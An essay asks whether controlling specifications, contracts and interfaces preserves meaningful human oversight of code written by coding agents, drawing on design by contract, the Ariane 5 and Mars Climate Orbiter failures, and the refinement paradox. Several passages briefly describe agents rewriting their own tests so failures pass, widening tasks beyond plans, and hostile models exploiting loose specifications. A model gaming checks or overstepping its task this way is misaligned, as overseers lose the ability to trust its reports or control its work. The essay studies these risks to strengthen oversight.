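# Does controlling specifications and interfaces preserve meaningful human oversight?

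## The claim, the vocabulary and the test for meaningful oversight

Human oversight of software is supervision by people who can tell what a program is doing, change it, and keep it from users when it is wrong. Programmers long did much of this by writing the code and reading their colleagues' code. Coding agents have disrupted this practice. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans the work, edits files, runs tools and tests, and repeats until the programming task is finished. Earlier code-completion tools, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes, only offered suggestions, and a programmer inspected each one before accepting, changing or rejecting it.

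Many teams have responded by leaving the specification, interfaces and architecture to people and the underlying code to agents. The people on these teams generally believe they still control the product.

### Why people stopped reading every line

The strongest version of the claim is that people can no longer read every line of code and don't need to, because whoever sets the specification, interfaces and architecture decides everything that matters.

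The first half of the claim follows almost directly from the numbers. Osmani (2026), who helps build a coding tool and discloses that interest, reports in *The Code Nobody Reads* that the typical engineer at the AI company Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Morris (2026) argues in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* that a person who insists on inspecting all of that code becomes the bottleneck.

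Reading code was also a less reliable check than people tend to assume. Anthropic studied the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that its automated reviewer would have stopped about one in three of them before release, had it checked each change. Osmani infers that careful human reviewers had looked at most of these changes and missed the bugs. The same essay cites a 2013 study at Microsoft, in which researchers classified 570 code-review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. In the rest, reviewers shared context, suggested better approaches or maintained team norms. But if review mostly taught people about the code, a team that stops reading it loses understanding that a better bug-finder won't restore.

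### A pricing function

The second half of the claim is the contested one, and a small program helps show what it means. Di Santi (2026) argues in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* that source code need no longer be what people maintain, and tries the idea on a function that prices a shop's orders.

A specification states what a program must do but leaves open how to do it. It can be written in ordinary language, in logic or as tests. Di Santi's specification requires the function to add up the items, subtract a volume discount that depends on the subtotal, and add the sales tax of the buyer's jurisdiction to what remains. The function must work in whole cents and round exact halves to the nearest even number. For an unrecognised jurisdiction, it must return an error and never silently apply a tax rate of zero.

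An interface is the declared boundary of a component. It specifies the operations other code may call, the data that crosses the boundary, and the promises about both. In this example, the operation is `price_order(items, jurisdiction)`, where each item has a product code, a unit price and a quantity of at least one. It returns four whole numbers (subtotal, discount, tax and total), with the promise that the discount never exceeds the subtotal and that subtotal − discount + tax = total exactly. If the subtotal is 10,000 cents, the discount for an order of that size is 10% and the tax rate is 8%, then the discount is 1,000 cents, the tax on the remaining 9,000 is 720, and the total is 9,720.

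The implementation is the code that carries this out. The architecture is the division of the whole system into components and the rules for which components may depend on which others. The shop's designers might set rules that the pricing specification doesn't cover, such as allowing the checkout page to call the pricing function, and allowing the pricing function to read the tax table but never to access customer records.

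The harness is the set of tools, permissions, rules and automatic checks that a coding agent works within. The shop's harness might let the agent edit the pricing code but not the tax table, and might run the tests after every edit. Morris distinguishes people "in the loop", who fix bad code themselves or tell the agent how to fix it, from people "on the loop", who change the harness so that the agent's next attempt is better.

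Di Santi had the model GPT-5.6 Luna implement the pricing specification ten times in LLVM, a low-level notation close to machine code that few programmers would want to read. No run had access to another's output. All ten versions passed the same 1,013 cases: nine hand-checked and boundary orders, four unknown jurisdictions and 1,000 random orders. Ten versions of a second program, which decides whether to grant access, passed 1,020 cases each.

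The claim held here, but the test was small and easy. A model that got the program wrong 26% of the time would still produce ten passes out of ten about one time in twenty. Both programs are single functions with no stored data, while most business software uses a database. Di Santi warns that an agent that discards the old implementation may also discard unwritten decisions that kept the existing data usable.

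### When the specification allows only one answer

A formal specification defines the set of programs that satisfy it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that this set can be wider than the user had in mind. Whoever picks one program from the set makes choices that the specification's writer did not make.

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, try to leave no such choices. In their language the programmer writes only specifications. A language model writes the code together with a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program, the verifier, checks the proof. The unusual part is a further obligation. Write *pre(x)* for the conditions a legal input *x* must meet, and *q(x, o)* for "output *o* is acceptable for input *x*". The model must then also prove that

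∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

In words, if two outputs are both acceptable for the same legal input, they are the same output. The model must also prove that every legal input has at least one acceptable output, which rules out specifications that contradict themselves.

Their example is finding the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification has two lines: the result *r* is in the list, and every number in the list is at most *r*. Only one result can qualify, because if two did, both would be in the list, so each would be at most the other and they would be equal. Without the first line, both 7 and 1,000 would qualify for the list 3, 7, 5.

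Henniger and colleagues conclude that once these proofs succeed, the generated code "never needs to be read". They make exceptions for faults in the verifier and for speed, since a hostile model could write code that is deliberately slow on some inputs. They also don't expect specifications to be free of mistakes. This version of the claim is the hardest to dismiss, but its standard is demanding. A pricing rule can probably meet it, whereas "a pretty website", Ferris and Bonilla's example of a request whose success is hard to measure, probably never will.

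### Compilers, libraries and contractors

Much of the claim's appeal comes from precedent. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and hardly anyone reads the result. Programmers call libraries whose code they have never read, and companies judge contractors by the product they deliver. Di Santi adds the example of GeneXus, a platform that generated Cobol, Java, C# or RPG code from a data dictionary, business rules, transactions and reports. Its users maintained these inputs and did not read the generated code.

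But trust in compilers took decades of work. Ferris and Bonilla trace the methods that took the place of inspection after FORTRAN, described in 1957, replaced large amounts of hand-written machine code. In 1967 McCarthy and Painter published a proof of correctness for a compiler of arithmetic expressions. By 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards had a suite of FORTRAN test programs. Translation validation, from 1998, checks each translation separately instead of proving the compiler correct. In 2009 Leroy reported a formally verified compiler, in which the proof covers the translator once and for all. By 2011 researchers were looking for bugs in C compilers by giving several of them the same random programs and comparing the results.

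Osmani's main reservation about extending this to agents is that nobody can certify an agent the way engineers certified older code generators, because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. That is true, but the lack of an exact source to check against is probably a deeper difference. Translation validation didn't need a certified translator because it compared each output with a source program that had an exact meaning. An agent working from ordinary language has no such source and has to infer what its user left unsaid. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers set out goals and boundaries in a plan, but agents could still read the plan differently, change its criteria, make unintended assumptions or widen the task. One developer used review partly to check that the agent wasn't "sneaking in extra work".

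An agent may also be able to edit its own tests. Suppose the pricing code fails the check on unknown jurisdictions. The agent can repair the code, or it can rewrite the check so that a zero tax rate passes, and the test report looks the same either way. A compiler has no access to the tests used to check it, but someone has to deliberately remove an agent's access.

Contractors are a closer precedent than compilers because, like agents, they guess at what the specification leaves out. But a contractor knows what they built, can answer questions about it and is liable for it. Compilers have engineers, and libraries have (or used to have) human maintainers. In all these cases, users could skip reading the code because somebody else understood it. When an agent writes the code and nobody reads it, there may be no person who understands it.

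### What makes oversight meaningful

Whether a specification and a harness can make up for that missing person depends on what oversight is for. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take its main purpose to be reducing risk and treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. They define a person's oversight of a system as effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

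Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives a person only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", as would an approval step that releases can bypass. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. For agentic coding, *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes this as understanding a project well enough to judge whether the agent's actions call for intervention, and cautions that test results don't necessarily show how a change fits the code around it.

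Self-control means that the person can settle on a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Osmani mentions an engineer who seems to be in much the same position and who wrote, two weeks into a new job, about spending days pressing enter on code nobody reads. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must both police fairness and recruit the best candidates has a conflict of roles, and so does a developer who must both meet a deadline and decide whether the product is safe to ship.

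The conditions for meaningful oversight can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. The conditions also affect one another. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than people who had a choice.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the worry that nobody will be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies well but was relying on the snow in the background.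 Code that passes every test because it fits their peculiarities would fail in the same way.

The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. A software team could easily have the same gap if the engineer who maintains the harness knows where the agent goes wrong but the manager who approves the release does not.

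Neither account requires anyone to read every line. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that being in the loop is not enough for control, and that control need not be direct, or close to the outcome in time and place. A person who acts only through a specification could therefore be in full control, at least in principle. Developers' practice is consistent with this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that their oversight starts before the agent has written anything, when they configure it and plan with it.

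*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act sets a comparable standard. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, spot anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance, override the output and stop the system. The high-risk category does not include coding agents as such. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the requirement from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU product law.

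For a team that has handed its code to agents, these conditions come down to four plain questions.

1. Can the person say what they want? A program can track only those reasons that somebody has managed to convey. For the pricing function, that includes thinking of the unknown jurisdiction before a customer turns up from one.
2. Can the person notice a departure? Suppose the code charges tax on the full 10,000 cents instead of the discounted 9,000. The total becomes 9,800, which looks plausible, and subtotal − discount + tax = total still holds.
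3. Can the person correct it? The means might be a clearer specification, a stricter harness or, if those fail, a change to the code itself, and the correction has to stick when the agent next rewrites the function.
4. Can the person refuse release? This takes a gate that nobody can walk around, and someone with the attention and the will to close it.

Under tracing, the answers should also point to the same identifiable person, but they can easily fail to. Someone who can refuse a release but cannot notice a departure cannot tell which releases to refuse. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case, who ran a healthcare platform without formal training in software, was roughly in this position for the less visible parts of the system.

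## How a contract at an interface binds whoever writes the code

People who don't read a program's code can still catch its mistakes if they have a precise standard to compare its behaviour with. The most developed standard of this kind is the contract, an interface specification that states what must hold before a call (preconditions), after it (postconditions) and between calls (invariants). These conditions are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code, so a contract looks like a good way to control an author whose work nobody reads.

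### The Hoare triple

The logic behind contracts comes from Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. In the notation that later became standard, the basic statement is

{P} S {Q}

The notation {P} S {Q} means that if condition P is true before program S starts, and S finishes, then condition Q is true afterwards. One example is {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5}.

Hoare gives rules for proving such statements without running the program. For an assignment, the proof works backwards from the result. Whatever must be true of x afterwards must already be true of the expression being assigned to it. If x has to be at least 0 after x := x − 30, then x − 30 has to be at least 0 beforehand, so x must start at 30 or more. When one step follows another, the first has to establish the condition the second needs.

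The triple only covers runs in which S finishes, a condition that is easy to overlook. Hoare's worked example divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y. The proof shows, with no precondition, that any run that finishes gives the right quotient and a remainder smaller than y. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, but the triple is still true because that run never finishes. Anyone who wants the program to stop has to specify that separately.

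Hoare also concluded that when a program needs changing, it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion. The idea that people can keep control of the specification and leave the code to agents rests largely on this conclusion.

### Who owes what

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned these conditions into duties. The caller of an operation is the client, and the code that carries it out is the supplier. The client must make the precondition true, and the supplier must then make the postcondition true. Meyer compares this to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the parcel weighs 8 kg, the courier has no obligation to the client.

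A broken clause therefore shows which side is at fault. A false precondition means a bug in the caller, while a false postcondition after a legal call means a bug in the supplier. This works only if exactly one side is responsible for each condition. Meyer's rule puts a condition either in the precondition or in an "if" inside the operation, never both. The rule goes against defensive programming, in which every operation checks everything. Meyer objects that extra checks add code with bugs of its own.

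Whoever designs the contract chooses which side handles an awkward case. The shop's pricing function has to accept an unknown jurisdiction and return an error, so the supplier handles that case. A stricter contract could make a known jurisdiction a precondition, and the checkout page would then have to ensure the jurisdiction is known before calling the function.

An invariant applies to a whole class, which is a type of object together with the operations on it. It must be true as soon as the program has created an object, and every operation that code outside the class can call must preserve it. It may be temporarily false during an operation.

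### A transfer between two accounts

Suppose a small bank only moves money between its own accounts. The contract for a transfer of x from account a to account b could be:

```
transfer(a, b, x)
  requires   x > 0
             a ≠ b
             balance(a) ≥ x
  ensures    balance(a) = old balance(a) − x
             balance(b) = old balance(b) + x
  invariant  the sum of all balances = the bank's fixed total
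```

Here "old" marks a value at the start of the call. Suppose a holds 100, b holds 50 and the other accounts hold 850, so the total is 1,000. Then `transfer(a, b, 30)` is a legal call. A straightforward implementation subtracts 30 from a and then adds 30 to b. After the first step the total is 970 and the invariant is false, but the operation hasn't finished. After the second step a holds 70, b holds 80, and the total is 1,000 again.

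The three preconditions serve different purposes. If a and b were the same account, the postconditions would require its balance to go both down and up by x, which no code could achieve. If x were −30, the transfer would take 30 from b without anyone having checked that b had it. The third precondition isn't needed to prove either postcondition. It is there because the bank doesn't want overdrafts, a business decision that somebody had to think of.

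Suppose a payments page calls `transfer(a, b, 130)`. Account a holds only 100, so the third precondition is false and the page is at fault. The supplier then has no duties, not even to leave the balances unchanged. If the bank checks preconditions while the program runs, the call stops before any money moves, and the error points to the page. Rewriting `transfer` or deleting the precondition would be the wrong repair.

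The supplier would violate the contract if, for example, an agent rewrote `transfer` to deduct a fee of 1 from what b receives. The page makes the legal call `transfer(a, b, 30)`. Account a ends with 70, but b ends with 79 instead of 80, and the total falls to 999. The second postcondition and the invariant are both false, and the new code is at fault. The bank can reject the code without reading it.

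However, code that also moved 5 from account c to account d would satisfy every clause of this contract, because a and b would have the right balances and the total would stay the same. The bank needs another clause that requires all other balances to stay unchanged.

Simultaneous calls also cause difficulty. Two pages could both check that account a holds 100 and then both request a transfer of 80. Both pages made the required check, but only 20 is left when the second call runs. Meyer acknowledges that preconditions may need a different interpretation when several processors work at once. The bank would probably have to make the check and the transfer a single step that no other call can interrupt.

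### Replacing one implementation with another

A caller's author often knows only the original contract, while the program runs a later version of the operation. Meyer treats the later version as a subcontractor, which may demand no more than the original and must promise no less. If P and Q are the original precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ are the replacement's, then

P ⇒ P′ and Q′ ⇒ Q

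A new `transfer` with a limit of 10,000 per call would require more, and some calls that used to be legal would fail. A version that credits b by the next morning instead of immediately would guarantee less. A version that also writes a receipt would guarantee more, which is fine. Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed around contracts, builds the rule into its syntax. A programmer who redefines an operation can only add alternatives to its precondition and further guarantees to its postcondition. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, state the general requirement that any property proved about objects of the original type should also hold for objects of the type that replaces it.

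The rule protects callers, but not necessarily the bank. A replacement that allows overdrafts has a weaker precondition than the original, so the rule permits it. If the bank wants no overdrafts, it has to add an invariant that no balance is below zero, because a precondition only limits what callers may ask for. This matters more with agents, which may rewrite the same function many times, because each rewrite counts as a replacement.

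Callers also have to avoid relying on anything outside the contract. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) argues that the benefits of dividing a program into modules depend on how one divides it. Parnas recommended dividing it by design decisions rather than by the processing steps in a flowchart. Chidera (2022), in notes that share the paper's title, quotes his method, which is to begin with a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change and design each module to hide one of them from the others. For instance, `transfer` should hide from the bank's other programs whether it keeps balances in memory or in a database. Those programs then can't depend on that choice, so an agent can change the storage without breaking them.

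### Checking clauses during a run and proving them beforehand

Eiffel lets developers choose, for each class, how many contract clauses the program checks as it runs, from none to all. By default, it checks only preconditions. Meyer reasons that most of the bugs in a published library have probably been fixed, while most of those in the new programs that call it have not. With agent-written code, this default may check the wrong side of the call, since the code being called is often the newest part of the system.

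A runtime check covers only the calls made during that run. A failed precondition stops the operation before it does anything, but the program detects a failed postcondition only after b has received the wrong amount, so it needs a way to undo the transfer. Someone can also switch the checks off to save time.

A proof covers every input that meets the precondition, before anyone runs the program, though it has assumptions of its own. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) shows how contracts let a proof handle one component at a time. Its example includes a small function, adapted from the AI-generated project VibeOS, that reads four bytes of memory without checking that they are there. The function is safe if every caller guarantees those four bytes, so a language model could be wrong to report the missing check as a bug.

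The tool has a language model propose a precondition. A solver then looks for inputs that meet the precondition and still cause an error, and the model uses these counterexamples to tighten the precondition. Once the solver has proved the function safe, the tool checks whether each caller meets the precondition, without analysing the function again. At the outer boundary of the program there are no known callers to check, so the proof assumes that the precondition holds.

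Instructions to a language model are weaker than either kind of clause. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) studies programs that call a language model as one of their components, and ranks constraints by who can break them. A constraint that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or malicious text in its input causes it to ignore the constraint. A constraint that the program checks fails only if the check has a bug. A "capability-bound" constraint doesn't fail, because the model has no means of breaking it.

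Suppose a bank lets a model decide on transfers and wants it to spend no more than 100. From weakest to strongest, the bank's options are to ask for this in the prompt, reject larger amounts in code, or give the model an account with only 100 in it. The same ranking seems to apply to coding agents. An instruction to respect an interface is a request, and it becomes binding only when something outside the agent enforces it.

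### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One part converted a value called the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error in such operations, but they protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. The horizontal bias was one of the three they left unprotected.

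Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. As a result, a value in a calculation that was useful only before lift-off became too large to convert. The conversion raised an error, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

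In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) called this a "reuse specification error". They wrote that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They proposed a precondition, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, and judged that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash. They didn't expect the mission to keep the checks on in flight, given its performance constraints. Checks during testing might have caught the error, but they expected more from reviewers. They argued that any competent quality team would have compared every call with the precondition and seen at once that the Ariane 5 software didn't meet it.

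Garlington (1997), who had worked on flight-control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, doubted almost every step of this argument in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. The Ariane team thought the overflow improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. Even the version that Jézéquel and Meyer wrote with hindsight has mistakes. It takes an integer, but the error occurred while the software was producing the integer, so the check would have come too late. It also has no lower bound, so it would accept a negative number too far below zero to convert. Reviewers would also have had to work through many such clauses without the Ariane 5 trajectory data they needed, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

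The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's findings support parts of both arguments. The board wrote that declaring the unit's operating restrictions would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory, which is close to Jézéquel and Meyer's point. It also found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure, and Garlington stresses that such a test needs no contracts. In a 1998 University of Bielefeld paper, Peter Ladkin found Jézéquel and Meyer's argument "fundamentally mistaken" and Garlington's critique broadly correct, but he used a different argument to reach a conclusion closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's.

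Garlington probably has the better case about this crash. Someone has to check that the caller meets a precondition, and the unit's supplier didn't have the trajectory data to do so. But if nobody writes the limit down, people may not realise there is anything to check. The 16-bit conversion was the kind of internal decision that Parnas would hide. It also limited which flights the unit could handle, so its users needed to know the limit, even if not the reason for it.

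A check in flight would probably not have saved the rocket. The software did detect the bad value, and the supplier had written it to shut down in that case, as the specification required. That rule made sense for random hardware faults, which are unlikely to hit both units at once, but it was wrong for a design error that both units shared.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

The interface specification for Mars Climate Orbiter did contain the right clause. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes a file that one piece of ground software produced for the navigation software. The file reported the impulse of the spacecraft's small thruster firings, which the specification required in newton-seconds. The ground software wrote pound-seconds instead. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor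 of 4.45.

The firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the small errors added up over the nine-month journey. The spacecraft was meant to pass Mars at a height of 226 km. Later estimates put its actual height at 57 km, below the 80 km minimum it could survive. NASA lost contact with it on 23 September 1999.

By Meyer's rule, the fault lay with the ground software, which broke its postcondition. The navigators were entitled to assume the units in the specification, but nobody enforced the requirement on units. According to NASA's board, the ground software's developers needed more training in the importance of following the specification, and nobody appeared to have tested the software against it from end to end.

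The same specification also defined the file's format, and mistakes in the format were noticed because they kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months. Once the format was corrected, the files could be read even though they contained numbers in the wrong unit. Within about a week of starting to use them in April 1999, the navigators could see that something was wrong with the data. They tried to sort it out by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting problems, and didn't find the cause until after the loss.

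*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* distinguishes the "expected contract", the constraints that a component's job requires, from the "implemented contract", the constraints that the code enforces. For the orbiter, the units were in the expected contract but not in the implemented one. Enforcing them would have taken some thought, because a program can't tell from a bare number whether it is in newton-seconds or pound-seconds. The file could have included a unit with every value, which would have exposed a mismatch as long as the labels were correct.

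The other option was to compare the file with an independent source. The spacecraft calculated its own velocity changes, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. NASA's board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the mistake.

### What the owner of a contract gets

If a contract is complete and somebody enforces it, its owner has a good deal of control over code that nobody reads. The owner can replace the code, or the agent that writes it, without renegotiating with every caller. When something breaks, the owner knows which side to repair, though not how. The owner can also reject a new version that fails a stated clause, without needing to understand it. Callers benefit too, because Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule entitles a client who meets the stated conditions to the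 promised result, and the supplier can't add conditions later.

Completeness is the harder of the two requirements. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) distinguishes full postconditions, which capture everything the program is meant to do, from partial ones. Partial postconditions are easier to write but catch fewer errors. For example, a partial postcondition for a sorting function might only require the output to be as long as the input, so a function that returned the list unsorted would meet it. Contracts written by a model may also omit or misstate requirements, so *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026), which uses a language model to write contracts that guide another model's code, adds a step to validate and repair them.

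An owner who hasn't read a program therefore controls it only through the clauses that somebody has written and enforced. The bank can reject the hidden fee of 1 without reading the code, but it has no grounds to reject the version that moves 5 from c to d until somebody thinks to add a clause that rules it out.

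## What an implementer can still decide while meeting the specification

The bank's contract was careless about accounts c and d, but most contracts leave some choice to whoever writes the code. The owner's control therefore depends on how much the contract leaves open and whether the owner would care about the choice.

### Refinement

Refinement is the relation between a specification and an implementation whose behaviour always lies within what the specification allows. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define it as inclusion between sets. If B(S) is the set of behaviours that specification S permits, and B(I) is the set of behaviours that implementation I can produce, then I refines S if and only if

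B(I) ⊆ B(S)

The specification's author defines the set of allowed behaviours, where a behaviour is the full record of one run. The implementer may choose any subset that contains at least one behaviour for each legal input.

Much of this freedom is harmless. Jaeger and Hardin (2009) point out in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* that if the specification is to sort some values, any sorting algorithm will do.

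The transfer contract leaves the implementer a choice that could do more harm. Suppose the bank has four accounts, with a = 500, b = 200, c = 300 and d = 0, and a page calls `transfer(a, b, 100)`. Afterwards a must hold 400, b must hold 300, and the total must still be 1,000. The bank wants 400, 300, 300, 0, but 400, 300, 250, 50 also satisfies every clause, even though 50 has moved from c to d. The final balances of c and d can be any two amounts that add up to 300. If balances are whole numbers and can't fall below zero, 301 different results satisfy the contract.

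Specifications this loose seem to be common. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong if every legal input has exactly one acceptable output, and weak if some legal input has more than one. They studied programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against its specification before the program runs. They show that a specification is weak by producing a second program that also passes the verifier, and an input for which the two programs give different outputs.

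One of their example programs calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also passes the verifier.

Of the 3,910 verified methods classified, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. That overstates the problem, because the larger of the two benchmarks includes weak specifications on purpose. How often weak specifications were mislabelled as strong is a better guide. In that benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled "strong" were weak, although a language model had written them to be strong. Human annotators did much better on the smaller benchmark, but they still labelled 19 weak specifications as strong, out of 218 methods. A weak specification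 isn't always a mistake, since a task like "find any free seat" should have several right answers.

An agent that writes its own contract may leave out the postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced a pipeline in which a language model solves Python exercises by first writing them in Dafny. The verifier accepted between 92% and 99% of the programs on three benchmarks, but about nine in ten of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier had checked such things as whether they terminate, but not whether they return the right answer. The paper blames the metric rather than the pipeline, whose example prompt has no postcondition either. Still, a manager who read "99% verified" in a report would probably assume that much more had been checked.

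### Nothing else changes

The bank can repair its contract with a frame condition, a clause that keeps everything else as it was:

for every account k other than a and b: balance(k) = old balance(k)

Now c must stay at 300 and d at 0, so only one of the 301 results remains. The invariant on the total also follows from the other clauses, because account a loses x, b gains x and no other balance changes.

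This clause covers only balances, so code that met it could still change the name on account c. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) gives the similar example of a deposit, where a proof needs to show that the account's number, owner and most other properties stay the same. To avoid a separate clause for each property, verification languages have the programmer name what an operation may change, and everything else must stay the same. *AutoFrame* (2018) describes versions of this in several languages, including Dafny and Eiffel. For the transfer, the programmer would write something like `modifies balance(a), balance(b)`, which also rules out changes to accounts and properties the programmer never thought about.

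But somebody has to keep these lists correct. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* describes them as tedious to write and update, and calls for tools to infer them from the code, though others on the same project didn't see much of a problem. When one such tool analysed a library with handwritten frame clauses, it found clauses that listed properties the code never changed, and a few that omitted properties it did change.

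Inferring from the code what a function may change wouldn't help the owner of agent-written code much. Given the version that moves 50 from c to d, a tool would correctly infer that `transfer` may change c and d, but a person would still have to decide that it must not.

### Time, memory and stored data

The transfer contract describes only the balances at the end of the call. An implementation could take an hour, use all of the server's memory, or copy every transfer to a separate file and still satisfy it. The bank could add a deadline or forbid the copying, but only if its specification can refer to time and files as well as balances.

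Jaeger and Hardin explain that refinement treats a program as a black box, in which only the inputs and outputs matter. Their example is a component that accepts numbers and reports the largest so far. The specification describes it as storing the whole set, while the implementation stores only the largest number and gives the same answers. An implementer could also keep every number when the specification mentions only one. If the numbers were patients' test results, a clinic would care whether the program kept them all, but nobody could tell from its answers.

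### The refinement paradox

Disclosure is harder to rule out than delay or storage, because code can disclose information through outputs that the contract allows. Suppose each transfer returns a receipt number, and the contract only requires the number to be new. The simplest code counts upwards. A customer who gets receipt 41,200 on Monday and 43,700 on Tuesday can work out that the bank made about 2,500 transfers in between. The contract allows this disclosure whether or not the programmer intended it.

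The standard example is starker. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The security policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The system satisfies the policy, because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. One valid implementation always outputs the secret:

| Secret | Outputs the specification allows | Output of the implementation |
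|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

Each output in the last column is allowed, so the implementation refines the specification, but it also reveals the secret. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) calls this the Refinement Paradox, and *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) traces it to a 1989 result by Jacob.

An inspector who looked at one run at a time would find nothing wrong. A run with secret 1 and output 1 is permitted. The inspector can detect the leak only by comparing that run with one in which the secret is 0. Clarkson and Schneider formalize this by treating a system as the set T of its possible runs. An ordinary requirement, such as "no balance falls below zero", is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system meets it if T ⊆ P. If the system meets the requirement, so does any implementation T′ ⊆ T, because T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P.

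Confidentiality is a requirement on the whole set of runs, T. It corresponds to a collection H of acceptable systems, which Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty, and the system meets it if T ∈ H. A subset of T may fall outside H, so ordinary refinement is safe only for policies under which every subset of an acceptable system is also acceptable. One such policy is that the public output is always the same, since removing runs can't create a difference between those that remain. Refinement can violate a policy that both outputs stay possible whatever the secret, because it can remove the runs that produce one of them. It can also violate a requirement that response time average under a second, because an implementation may keep only the slow runs.

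McIver and Morgan deny that this is a paradox, because ordinary refinement doesn't preserve speed either and nobody finds that mysterious. They are right about the mathematics, but the danger is that people will take a proof of compliance to cover things it doesn't. Jaeger and Hardin warn that a malicious developer could exploit a weak specification and still deliver a machine-checked proof that the system complies. Code review or testing might expose the problem, but people expect formal methods to reduce the need for both. Jaeger and Hardin also caution that real cases are much harder to detect than their deliberately simple examples.

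### Security-preserving refinement

One defence is to write specifications that leave no choice of output. Henniger and colleagues' language, with its proof that only one output is acceptable, would exclude the system that may output either 0 or 1. Jaeger and Hardin consider this impractical as a general way to ensure confidentiality. No procedure can decide for every specification whether it allows only one output, and a specification that does can come to allow several when the data takes a new form, for example when an ordered list represents an unordered set. Allowing only one output also doesn't stop a program from revealing information through how long it takes to run.

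Another defence is to require a random choice with stated probabilities. According to *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012), refinement can't remove such a choice. If the output must be 0 or 1 with equal probability, a program that always outputs the secret no longer meets the specification.

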